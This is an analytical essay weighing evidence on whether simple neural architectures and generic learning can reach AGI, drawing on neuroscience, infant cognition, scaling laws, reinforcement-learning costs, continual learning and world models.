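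Evidence from brain damage is also mixed. Adults who lose the face region have lasting trouble with faces, as Zador notes. This shows that the region is specialised, but it could have become so through learning, and an adult brain may be less able to relearn the skill. Damage in infancy is more informative. In 2000, Martha Farah and colleagues described a boy whose brain was damaged when he was one day old. He still could not recognise faces at 16, so no other part of his cortex had learned to do it.

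Language recovers much better. In 2022 Elissa Newport and colleagues reported on young people who had lost the usual language areas in the left hemisphere to a stroke around birth. The participants understood sentences about as well as their healthy siblings, using the matching areas on the right. This flexibility is impressive, but language moved to the mirror-image position, which suggests that some parts of the cortex suit it better than others.

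### What the genome can hold

The genome limits how much can be innate. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Specifying where one synapse connects means picking out one neuron among about 100 billion, which takes 37 bits. Zador multiplies this by the number of synapses to get 3.7 × 10^15 bits for the whole brain. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, without counting the strength of each connection.

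A small enough animal does not face this limit. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and a list of its connections would fit into about 7 kilobytes. The wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

Cannell and Zador draw opposite conclusions from the same arithmetic about the genome's capacity. Cannell infers that the genome specifies large, repetitive modules and leaves the details to learning. Zador infers that the genome holds compressed wiring rules, which produce much of what animals can do at birth. He calls the genome's limited capacity a "genomic bottleneck" and thinks this limit may help by favouring general rules over details that would suit only one situation.

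The genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but it could still encode innate skills. In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues trained small networks to generate the weights of larger ones, much as a genome generates a brain. They compressed several standard networks by a factor of hundreds or more, and some of the regenerated networks performed almost as well as the originals before any further training.

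The genome is large by the standards of AI code. Much of it has no known function, and Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8.2 per cent. That share could hold up to 64 megabytes, or 200 times the size of nanochat, Karpathy's complete system for training a chatbot. Much of that must be used to build the liver, the immune system and other parts of the body, but even a tenth of it would leave room for many specialised circuits. This calculation is consistent with Cannell's claim that the brain's prior is tiny compared with what a person learns, but it doesn't follow that the prior contains hardly any domain-specific knowledge, as he also claims.

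### What animals and infants know

A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Different species of deer mice dig tunnels of different length and complexity, and Zador reports that mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. He explains that evolution would favour innate ability because a species born with 98 per cent of its adult ability will lose fewer young than one that is born with 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest, provided the adults are equally capable. Learning is an advantage when it makes the adults more capable, for example by letting them find the local fruit trees.

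These examples show that genomes can encode complex behaviour. They are less informative about people, who are helpless at birth and spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, as Zador acknowledges. Many innate behaviours also depend on parts of the brain outside the cortex, which nobody claims are as uniform as the cortex itself. A defender of universal learning can accept a fair number of innate circuits in those parts and still believe that a generic cortex learns mathematics and law.

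The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that human infants start with specific knowledge. Her theory of core knowledge proposes a handful of innate systems, including ones for objects, numbers, places and other people's actions. For instance, infants look longer when an object seems to pass through a wall, as if surprised. A 2009 study by Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues tested newborns who were at most a few days old and so had had very little time to learn about numbers. The newborns looked longer at pictures when the number of objects matched the number of syllables they heard, provided the mismatched number was three times larger or smaller.

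Results with older infants are weaker evidence for innateness than the experiment with newborns, because learning can explain them more easily. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta trained a network to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos. The network learned to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and did better than chance even when trained on only a week of video. By three or four months, an infant has been awake for several times that long. A generic method can therefore learn some core knowledge about objects from a realistic amount of experience, though this doesn't show that infants learn it the same way.

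Zador concludes that only a machine with a structure like the brain's will match people. He wrote in 2019 that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Transformers, whose wiring is not closely modeled on the cortex, have since reached expert level on many tests of language and mathematics, so his conclusion now looks wrong for those abilities. But he based his conclusion just as much on physical skills, such as building a nest or loading a dishwasher, which those tests do not measure.

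### How much data a child needs

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. The developers of the strongest models seldom publish the size of their training data, but Alibaba reported training its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. In the table, a token counts as three quarters of an English word.

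| Learner | Words heard or read |
|---|---|
| Child, by age 13 | Under 100 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | About 225 billion |
| Qwen3 (2025) | About 27 trillion |

Qwen3 was trained on at least 270,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. At 7 million words a year, a child would need almost four million years to hear that many.

Vision shows a similar gap. Hasson and colleagues describe a face recognition network that trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, whereas a person knows roughly 5,000 faces. They predict that the same network would behave more like a person if it trained on only 5,000 faces. Some of the extra data therefore gives the network abilities that people don't have. Language models also use some of their extra data this way, to learn dozens of languages and the contents of whole libraries.

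Children also learn from more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. But most of this visual data is repetitive. Children born blind learn to talk at close to the usual age, so visual data can't account for most of the difference in how much language children and models need.

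### Built-in structure and the child's data

Brenden Lake and colleagues made the classic case for adding structure to neural networks in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argued that people learn quickly because they build causal models of the world, combine familiar parts into new wholes, and have an early grasp of physics and of other minds. They called this early grasp "start-up software" and left open how much of it is innate.

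Their main example was handwriting. A person who sees one character from an unfamiliar alphabet can usually pick out another copy of it from 20 candidates. Lake and two colleagues had earlier written a program that works out which series of pen strokes probably produced a character. The program made errors on 3.3 per cent of trials, people on 4.5 per cent, and a convolutional network on 13.5 per cent. The program's success shows the value of a good prior, but people had to build that prior, the idea of pen strokes, into the program for this particular task.

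Lake's second example was the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which DeepMind's network scored less than a tenth as much as a person despite far more practice. Later systems closed much of this gap. In 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, exceeded the human tester's score on the median game of a 26-game test after two hours of play, starting from random weights. Its design included a search through possible moves but no built-in concepts of objects or agents.

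Lake's later research also weakened the case. In 2023 he and Marco Baroni trained a standard transformer on a long series of small puzzles that used invented words and each had their own grammar. The network learned to combine new words as systematically as people do, an ability that critics had long said such networks lacked. The network needed no special architecture, though Lake and Baroni had to design suitable training for it.

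#### One child's recordings

In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues asked what a generic network could learn from a real child's experience. They used 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of a boy's waking life, from a camera he wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired frames from the video with transcripts of what people around him were saying.

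The network converts each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for a frame and an utterance more alike if the two occurred together, and less alike otherwise. The word "ball" is heard more often when a ball is in view, so its numbers gradually become more like those for pictures of balls.

When the network had to choose which of four pictures matched a word, it was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet scored only about 5 points higher, but both were tested on frames from the boy's own recordings. On new pictures of objects against a plain background, the accuracy of the boy's network fell to about 35 per cent. The experiment shows that a learner can begin to connect nouns to things without innate knowledge of words or objects. However, the network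 did not learn to talk, and the speech in its transcripts was already divided into words.

#### The BabyLM competition

The BabyLM competition tests grammar and basic comprehension more directly, using models trained on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers reported that the winning design in 2023 scored higher on these tests than models trained on trillions of words. A human amount of text therefore contains enough information for a general network to learn much of English grammar, which is hard to reconcile with Carruthers's claim that language can't be learned without substantial innate assumptions.

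The winners did not learn as efficiently as children, however. Some of these models went through the same text hundreds of times, and in 2024 the organisers found that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training. For 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the text. No 2024 entry that learned from both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline, although a child's experience seems to combine the two. Grammar is also one of the easier things for larger models to learn, and none of these small models can reason nearly as well as they do.

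### Evolution as pretraining

A common reply to the data gap is that evolution has already pretrained the newborn. Zador describes two nested learning processes. An animal learns from its own life in the inner process, while natural selection adjusts the genome over generations in the outer one, with the number of offspring as the reward. The outer process has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Training an AI model has to do the work of both processes, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning".

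This makes the comparison between the words a child hears and the words a model reads less unfair to AI, but the analogy is limited. A developer who adapts a pretrained model starts with all its weights, while an infant inherits only what fits in the genome. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 450 times the capacity of the human genome. Evolution could have passed on a good learning rule, useful drives, an overall wiring plan and a limited stock of specific circuits, but the genome is too small to hold anything like the detailed knowledge in a pretrained language model.

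Evolution also could not have prepared people for much of what they now learn, such as calculus or driving. Zador notes that modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and that there is no evidence that their brains work on principles missing from a mouse's. He infers that language and reasoning may be relatively easy to add to a mammal's brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Both observations fit the scaling hypothesis because they suggest that much of human intelligence came from enlarging an existing design, though that design had already taken evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce.

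If evolution's pretraining explains why children need so little data, the child's prior contains a great deal of useful information, and the brain is a poor example of a simple prior combined with universal learning. If the prior is simple, evolution explains little of the child's advantage, and current networks must be much less efficient learners than brains. A defender can't fully claim both simplicity and the evolutionary explanation, but can hold that evolution explains part of the data gap and that the brain partly supports simplicity.

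The concession is less damaging to the claim that learning is a path to AGI. Natural selection is also a generic process, and it had no designer who understood vision or language. If a simple search produced the brain's prior, engineers might obtain a comparable one by training, without working out its contents. That training might require large amounts of data and computation, as it does now, and the brain's existence doesn't guarantee that engineers could supply enough.

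### Does the brain use backpropagation?

Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error by sending the error backwards through the network and multiplying it by the weights along the way. If a unit connects to the output with a weight of 3 and the output's error is 2, the error sent back to the unit is 3 × 2 = 6. Synapses carry signals in one direction, so a brain would need separate return connections whose strengths matched those of the forward ones. Neuroscientists know of no mechanism that keeps them matched so exactly.

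The return weights may not need to match the forward weights exactly. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues trained networks whose return weights were random and fixed. With a return weight of 0.5 in place of 3, the unit in the example receives a signal of 1 instead of 6, which still points in the right direction. With a return weight of −0.5, the signal points in the wrong direction at first, but in the networks they trained, the forward weights adjusted until the signals became useful. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found in 2018 that this method and several others did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

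Cannell acknowledged in 2015 that there was little consensus about how the brain solves this problem. He favoured target propagation, in which the return connections carry a signal to each layer indicating what activity would have been better. Some researchers, including Lillicrap and Geoffrey Hinton, have since argued that the brain approximates backpropagation by similar means, but no experiment has settled the matter.

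Cannell also reports that a wide variety of learning algorithms develop features like those in the visual cortex when trained on suitable images. This supports his view that data shapes the structure of a general learner. It also means that finding such features in both brains and deep networks is only weak evidence that they learn in the same way. If the brain's learning rule is very different from gradient descent, the brain shows that some learning rule can reach human intelligence, but not that gradient descent can. If the brain's rule is also more efficient, that would explain part of the child's advantage without any innate knowledge, and AI developers would need a better learning algorithm more than Spelke's core knowledge or Lake's start-up software.

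## What present systems may lack

Premise 5, that the same means can cover the remaining distance to AGI, could fail in two ways. Developers might run out of data or money first, or the present kind of training might never produce some ability, no matter how much of it they do. The limits on data and money are easier to estimate because the benefits of enlarging a network follow regular curves.

### Scaling laws

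A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size, its data or the computation used to train it. For GPT-3 and its smaller relatives, *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses the 2020 formula

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048.

C is the computation in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a day's work for a machine that does 10^15 operations a second.

| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss |
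|---|---|
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 |
| 3.64 million (a thousand times as much) | 1.24 |
| 6.8 billion (1.9 million times as much) | 0.87 |

A loss of 1.73 is equivalent to guessing among about 5.6 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.24 to guessing among about 3.5.

Branwen thought GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss of 3.3, so a further fall of about 30 per cent from the next thousandfold increase looked modest. But he seems to have mixed units. He calculated the 3.3 with base-2 logarithms, while the formula uses natural logarithms, which give GPT-2 a loss of about 2.3. On that scale, GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, so the next fall would be slightly larger than the one that had impressed him. The comparison is rough because the two losses come from different collections of text.

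In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law after training more than 400 models. They concluded that developers had been making networks too large for the amount of text they used. Their formula has separate terms for the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training text, which gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Its successor Chinchilla used about the same amount of computation but had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. Chinchilla also did better on most benchmarks.

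The 1.69 is a floor that no amount of training can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The 2020 formula has no floor, so it must fail at some point as its predicted loss falls toward zero. The floor's height is uncertain, and a later reanalysis of the same experiments put it at 1.82.

By Hoffmann's figures, Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.25 above the floor. Halving that gap takes 7.7 times as many weights and 11.9 times as much text, or about 90 times the computation. This is far less than the factor of 1.9 million in the table, but it also reduces the loss by much less. Neither formula predicts which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

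### Lower loss and better abilities

The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, disputes the argument for scaling because he doubts that useful abilities will arrive fast enough as the loss falls. He accepts that developers can keep lowering the loss, that it may reach its minimum, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities. If the next real gain in intelligence needs ten times the computation, somebody will pay for it. But if it needs 10^100 times, or if most of the abilities that matter depend on the last small reduction in loss before the minimum, the perfect predictor is irrelevant to what anyone can build.

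Branwen cited GPT-3's clear improvement over GPT-2 as evidence of fast gains. nost replied that GPT-3, given examples in its prompt, did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a network 500 times smaller that had been trained further on each task. He thought size mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Larger models wrote more text before making an absurd mistake, but the mistakes were just as absurd. For example, in one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter story, a character kills Dumbledore, who later appears in the hospital wing.

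He published this as an unfinished draft that he no longer fully endorsed, and added that another project had found some tasks on which performance jumped at around 100 billion weights. He forecast that little would come of language models' abstract reasoning, and the mathematics they produced in 2026 showed that he was badly wrong. But those models used RL and long chains of reasoning as well as pretraining, so his narrower doubt about what a lower prediction loss achieves by itself has not been tested cleanly.

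### The stock of text

Before GPT-3, Branwen doubted pretraining partly because it might need more text than exists. GPT-3's success removed that doubt for him, but larger models need more text. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. They expected developers to exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate.

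Under Hoffmann's formula, halving the gap to the floor from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 17 trillion tokens, and halving it again would take about 200 trillion. A third halving would take more than 2,000 trillion, which is beyond even the top of the range for that stock. Better selection of text would stretch the supply, as would model-generated text that a program can check, but the formula doesn't account for either.

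### The cost of reinforcement learning

Ord writes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pretraining had stalled by late 2024, and that developers turned to RL and to longer reasoning while a model is in use. In October 2025, Ord estimated how much further RL could go in *How Well Does RL Scale?*.

He started from two graphs OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model use 100 times as much computation on its answers raised its score on AIME, the school mathematics contest, from about 20 to 80 per cent. Using 100 times as much RL in training raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The RL graph was half as steep, so by this reckoning going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much RL. Data for the later model o3 fitted the pattern, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26 to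 88 per cent.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the one before. Earlier research suggested that reasoning with 1,000 times as much computation gives a boost similar to one such generation. RL needs twice as many powers of ten as reasoning does for the same boost, so matching a generation's improvement would take a million times as much RL computation.

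The first increases in RL added little to total training compute because they started from almost nothing. If RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 units. Once the two use the same amount, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that RL gains requiring little extra compute were nearly over, and that developers "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

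Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning is often a better use of computation than more reinforcement learning (RL), but objects that Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on graphs with no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better methods can also change the slope. In one experiment, at a much smaller scale than o1, an improved RL algorithm gained more than twice as much from each increase in computation as a standard one. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget.

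Results from 2026 fit Epoch AI's view better. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath rose enormously in the year after Ord wrote, although he had expected only one more improvement that needed little extra computation. These results don't refute his slopes, since developers rarely disclose how much computation they used, and better training tasks may have contributed more than extra computation did. But a forecast that treated o1's slope as a fixed property of RL would have been wrong within months.

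### The cost of long reasoning

Developers pay for training once but for reasoning every time somebody uses the model. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) used a METR chart to estimate what AI agents cost per hour of the human work they replace. People cost about $120 an hour. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 at its cheapest but $350 on tasks so long that it failed half the time. Grok 4 cost 40 cents at its cheapest and $13 when its performance began to plateau. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which suggested that METR's trend came partly from unsustainable spending. Ord warned that the sample was small and that METR's prices for the OpenAI models might be too high.

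Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later reached the opposite conclusion, finding that successive leading models had not become more expensive relative to people at their 50 per cent time horizons. Even when it limited spending on each task to 1/32 of the human cost, or $3.75 an hour at Ord's rate, the horizon doubled about every three months. Its companion post, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that the total cost can rise simply because models now take on larger tasks, just as a person costs more for a week's work than for an hour's. The rising total threatens further progress only if the cost per unit of work is rising too.

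Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. METR (2026) distinguishes the score a model reaches with very high spending from the spending needed to reach a fixed score. Ord looked at new abilities when they first appear, while Epoch AI looked at how their price changes afterwards. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that this price falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Reaching 27 per cent on FrontierMath took o4-mini about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million that December, at around a third of the cost. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that prices fell rapidly, but observed that much of the progress on benchmarks had required more expensive models.

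If these trends last, an AGI might be very expensive at first and affordable a few years later. Epoch AI gives the example of a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it and $500 two years later. The decline in cost could slow, since small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be more brittle, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage of computing capacity for long agent tasks if demand keeps growing. These problems could cause delay, but they aren't evidence for the critics' view that present methods won't lead to AGI.

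### Learning on the job

Sutton's main complaint about language models is that they do not learn from what happens to them. In his conversation with Patel, he defined knowledge as claims about a stream of experience, such as what will follow a given action. An agent can test these claims against its experience and correct them throughout its life. Patel agreed that it is strange for AI systems to solve hard mathematics while lacking this ability, which all mammals have.

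Patel described a practical gap in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models, and he attributed the slow uptake of AI in large companies to missing abilities rather than timid managers. A new employee may be of little use in the first month but improves with each correction, whereas a language model starts the next conversation with the same weights.

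#### Why networks forget

If a developer keeps training a model while people use it, the new training tends to damage what the model has already learned. Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results, and both weights start at 0. It first learns that the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2, which moves both weights to 1. Then it trains only on a new example, in which the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. Because the second input is 0, its weight stays at 1, while the first weight rises to 3. The model now gets the new example right but answers 4 to the old one. Gradient descent would have found weights of 3 and −1, which fit both examples, if training had continued on the old example too.

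Pretraining avoids overwriting earlier learning by mixing all its subjects together. An assistant that learned from one office's work would need a way to protect what it had learned before, either by training again on old material or by limiting which weights can change.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks in a row. With one setting, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. They largely fixed this by continually resetting a tiny share of the least useful units to random values. This method uses no knowledge of images and changes ordinary training only slightly.

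*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can keep learning. The agent is part of the world it has to predict, so the world always contains more than the agent can represent, however large the agent is. It is scored on how much continued learning reduces its prediction error compared with a copy that has stopped learning, so it has to keep seeking experiences that are new but learnable. Standard deep networks struggled to sustain this. Deep linear networks, which leave out the step that lets a network represent curves, did better as they grew. The problem is artificial, but enlarging a standard network did not solve it.

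#### Memory in notes

Present systems have a partial substitute for lasting learning, which is a kind of learning within a single conversation. Patel gave Sutton the example of a model working on a mathematics problem, which may notice that its approach is wrong and start again. Sutton was unimpressed because this produces no lasting change. A harness can preserve some of this learning by saving the model's notes, as the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses did for Astra.

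Notes work well for storing facts, rules and plans, but poorly for skills that people cannot put into words. A long job also produces more notes than a model can reread at every step. Notes may still be enough for much office work, where people also rely on documents to pass on what they know.

Opinions differ on how hard it is to solve continual learning fully. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither claim came with a published method, and both men work for a company that benefits from confidence in its models.

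Patel argues in his December 2025 essay that if models will soon learn on the job, developers have no reason to pay to train them in particular skills beforehand. Since developers do pay for this, he concludes that models won't soon learn on the job and that AGI is not imminent. But companies might pay for such training even if better models are coming, because it is profitable for the year or two before they arrive. A model with fixed weights might also count as AGI if its skills were broad enough and its notes good enough, since AGI has to be able to do most cognitive work but need not learn it the way people do. His argument is stronger for jobs that depend on unwritten local knowledge that takes months to acquire.

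Even solving this problem might not bring a sudden leap. A reader's comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site quotes Patel's guess that the gains would diminish as more copies of a model were deployed, because the millionth AI consultant would see little that the others had missed.

### Learning from few examples

Sutskever helped build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest and later co-founded OpenAI. In November 2025 he said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expects another age of research to follow. He thinks making models 100 times larger would help but would not transform them. CTech reports that he thinks the solution is a basic principle of machine learning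 that nobody has yet found.

Sutskever illustrated the problem with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes the best in the field, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks language models resemble the first student, because developers train them on a huge number of problems like those in the benchmarks.

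TeamDay's *Ilya Sutskever on Why Models Still Can't Generalize Like Humans* reports that Sutskever also compares models with teenagers, who can drive after about ten hours of practice. The comparison favors the teenager, who has already spent sixteen years learning to see, move and anticipate what others will do. A fair comparison would use a network with similar preparation. Sutskever answers this kind of objection by arguing that people also learn quickly and reliably in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. That supports his belief that the human learning rule is itself better.

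Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence against Sutskever's view. Ten months after the interview, it worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median successful human player, which a system that could only repeat well-practised solutions would not do. Sutskever could reply that Astra needed an immense amount of training to learn this quickly, and that developers still buy separate practice environments for spreadsheets and web browsers. These observations can both be true, because pretraining and RL may be very inefficient ways to produce a system that then learns efficiently within a task.

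Sutskever's complaint is therefore a stronger objection to the cost of this training than to the claim that it can lead to AGI. If practice on enough different tasks yields a model that copes with new ones, developers can reach AGI by paying for that practice. They would fail if useful tasks ran out, or if the ability stayed confined to tasks with clear rules and scores. Sutskever has an interest in the matter too, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue its own approach.

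### Models of the physical world

LeCun has long argued that a system trained mainly on text will not reach human intelligence, because text contains too little of what people and animals know about the physical world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that learns from video to predict what will happen and uses its predictions to plan.

Predicting every pixel of a video would waste most of the computation on details such as the movement of leaves. LeCun's design instead uses two networks to convert the visible and hidden parts of the video into separate lists of numbers, and trains a third to predict the hidden part's list from the visible part's. The lists can leave out whatever is unpredictable. The training has to prevent the networks from producing the same list for every video, because the predictions would then be perfect but the lists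 would contain no information about the video.

Meta tested the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only about 62 hours of robot recordings. The system predicts the results of many possible actions and picks the one whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. It controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and succeeded in 65 to 80 per cent of its attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. These tasks are simple for a small child, but the system did them without anyone having programmed the laws of motion into it.

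Sutton goes further than LeCun and questions whether language models have a world model at all. He told Patel that they imitate people, who do have one. Patel thinks they contain the best world models anyone has yet built. Experiments support each of them in part. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, its moves changed to suit the altered board. But the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted them accurately without learning the law of gravitation. Learning to predict can therefore produce a model of the world, but not necessarily the one a scientist wants.

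By September 2026 Astra could discover the rules of a small simulated world by acting in it, which meets part of Sutton's demand. That world was a grid of coloured squares with no friction, weight or hidden parts, so LeCun's objection still applies to machines that must handle real objects. The objection matters less if AGI means the ability to do cognitive work, because much of that work is done on a computer, although engineers, surgeons and builders must anticipate how things will move and break. Douglas predicted that robotics would soon improve much faster than people expect.

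### When an addition changes the route

If any of these critics is right, developers will have to add something. Whether that would refute Cannell depends on what they add.

| Addition | Example | Bearing on simple architecture plus universal learning |
|---|---|---|
| More scale | More text, weights or RL | What the claim predicts |
| New training objective | LeCun's prediction of abstract descriptions | Compatible, though somebody had to think of it |
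| New general component | Lasting memory that works for any subject | Compatible, but the design becomes less simple |
| Hand-built domain knowledge | Programmed rules of physics or grammar | Contradicts the claim if AGI cannot do without it |

Sutton, Sutskever and LeCun all reject the idea that larger language models are enough, but none of them is asking for hand-built domain knowledge. Sutton wants agents that learn from experience, Sutskever wants a better principle of learning, and LeCun wants systems that predict something different. LeCun's system has more parts than a language model, including a planner, but he expects it to learn its physics. All three can accept that general learning is the way to AGI.

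This agreement makes Cannell's claim look strong, but partly because the claim allows for so much. If it can absorb each new objective and component, as Cannell did with the neural Turing machine's memory, it can be wrong only if AGI needs a large body of hand-programmed knowledge, which few researchers now expect.

The strong scaling hypothesis is a riskier claim because it predicts that one uniform network will develop the missing abilities as it grows. If AGI arrived only after researchers had separately invented a memory system, a planner, a method of exploration and a new learning rule, the history would look much more like the weak scaling hypothesis, in which people must find the brain's algorithms piece by piece. This would be true even if every part were general and every weight learned.

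Additions are less suspicious if somebody expected them. In 2020 Branwen asked whether GPT-3 would lead to a transformer 100 times larger, trained on several kinds of data and serving as the core of an agent that learned by RL on thousands of tasks, such as coding. In October 2025 he added a note to *The Scaling Hypothesis* saying "Roughly, yes". He can fairly count RL after pretraining as part of the route he had in mind. He had also expected lasting learning from experience to come naturally with continued training. If it needs a special mechanism, that should count against his view.

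Researchers can also test whether an addition stays necessary by removing it from a larger model and checking whether the model still has the ability. OpenAI did something similar with o3, which outscored o1-ioi without the hand-made selection procedure that o1-ioi used. An addition that only saves computation is not necessary. If removing an addition hurts large models as much as small ones, scaling would not have replaced it. Dohare's reset of unused units and the harness memory on ARC-AGI-3 are good candidates for this test.

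### AI systems as inventors

A defender of premise 5 can also reply that AI systems may find the missing pieces themselves. Developers would then only need the present method to produce a system that can do AI research well. In a small-scale precedent, a DeepMind system discovered a reinforcement learning rule from the experience of simulated agents.

METR has compared human and AI performance on the NanoGPT speedrun, an AI research task in which contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4 per cent each. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each further 1 per cent takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI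 models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. At the human rate, $10,000 should buy a speed-up of about 4 per cent, but the agents made only small contributions.

The agents started from code that experts had already refined 78 times, so this was a hard test, and they might find much more in a less optimised setting. In other ways the speedrun was unusually easy, because contributors can time a run and see at once whether an idea has worked. A researcher looking for Sutskever's missing principle would have no such score. They would have to decide which failures of current models matter, and might wait months to learn whether a new method still works at scale.

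Broader evidence from inside the AI companies is more favourable. METR thinks Anthropic's own AI has considerably sped up the company's research, although OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Such systems can speed up research that people direct. They could help find a new learning rule by running many more experiments, even if people supplied the idea.

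Relying on AI systems to find the missing idea is somewhat circular. Original research takes judgment about unfamiliar problems and learning that builds up over months, which are close to the abilities the critics say these systems lack. If the systems can do that work unaided, much of the gap has already closed; otherwise, people will have to supply the idea.

Success would also support some versions of Cannell's claim more than others. If an AGI used a learning rule invented by a language model, it would show that simple networks and generic training are a path to AGI, because following that path would have led to it. But it would not show that present methods were enough, because the AGI would depend on an idea that earlier systems lacked.

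## How far the success should move a forecast

Deep learning's success supports the view that simple architectures and generic learning lead to AGI only to the extent that this success was more likely if the view is true than if it is false. The main rival view is that AGI also needs a lot of built-in structure, such as ready-made concepts of objects and people, or a separately engineered memory and planner. How much the benchmark record should move a forecast therefore depends on how surprising that record would be if the rival view were true.

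Most of *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) is a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, but Patel ends with his own opinion. He thought that progress up to GPT-4 had made more sense to people who believed in scaling. A sceptic could explain GPT-4 as a huge lookup table that would never generalise, but Patel noted that no sceptic had put that explanation on record beforehand.

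If critics predict only that learning will stall somewhere, their view fits any record so far, because they can move the stalling point after each success. A fairer test assigns a probability to each possible stalling point. As an invented example, suppose abilities come in ten stages of difficulty and that, if AGI needs built-in structure, learning alone is equally likely to stall at any of them. Learning would then have had a 4 in 10 chance of passing the first six stages. If it was certain to pass them on the view that simple architectures and generic learning lead to AGI, that record is 2.5 times as likely on this view as on the critics' view. After nine stages, the record would be ten times as likely.

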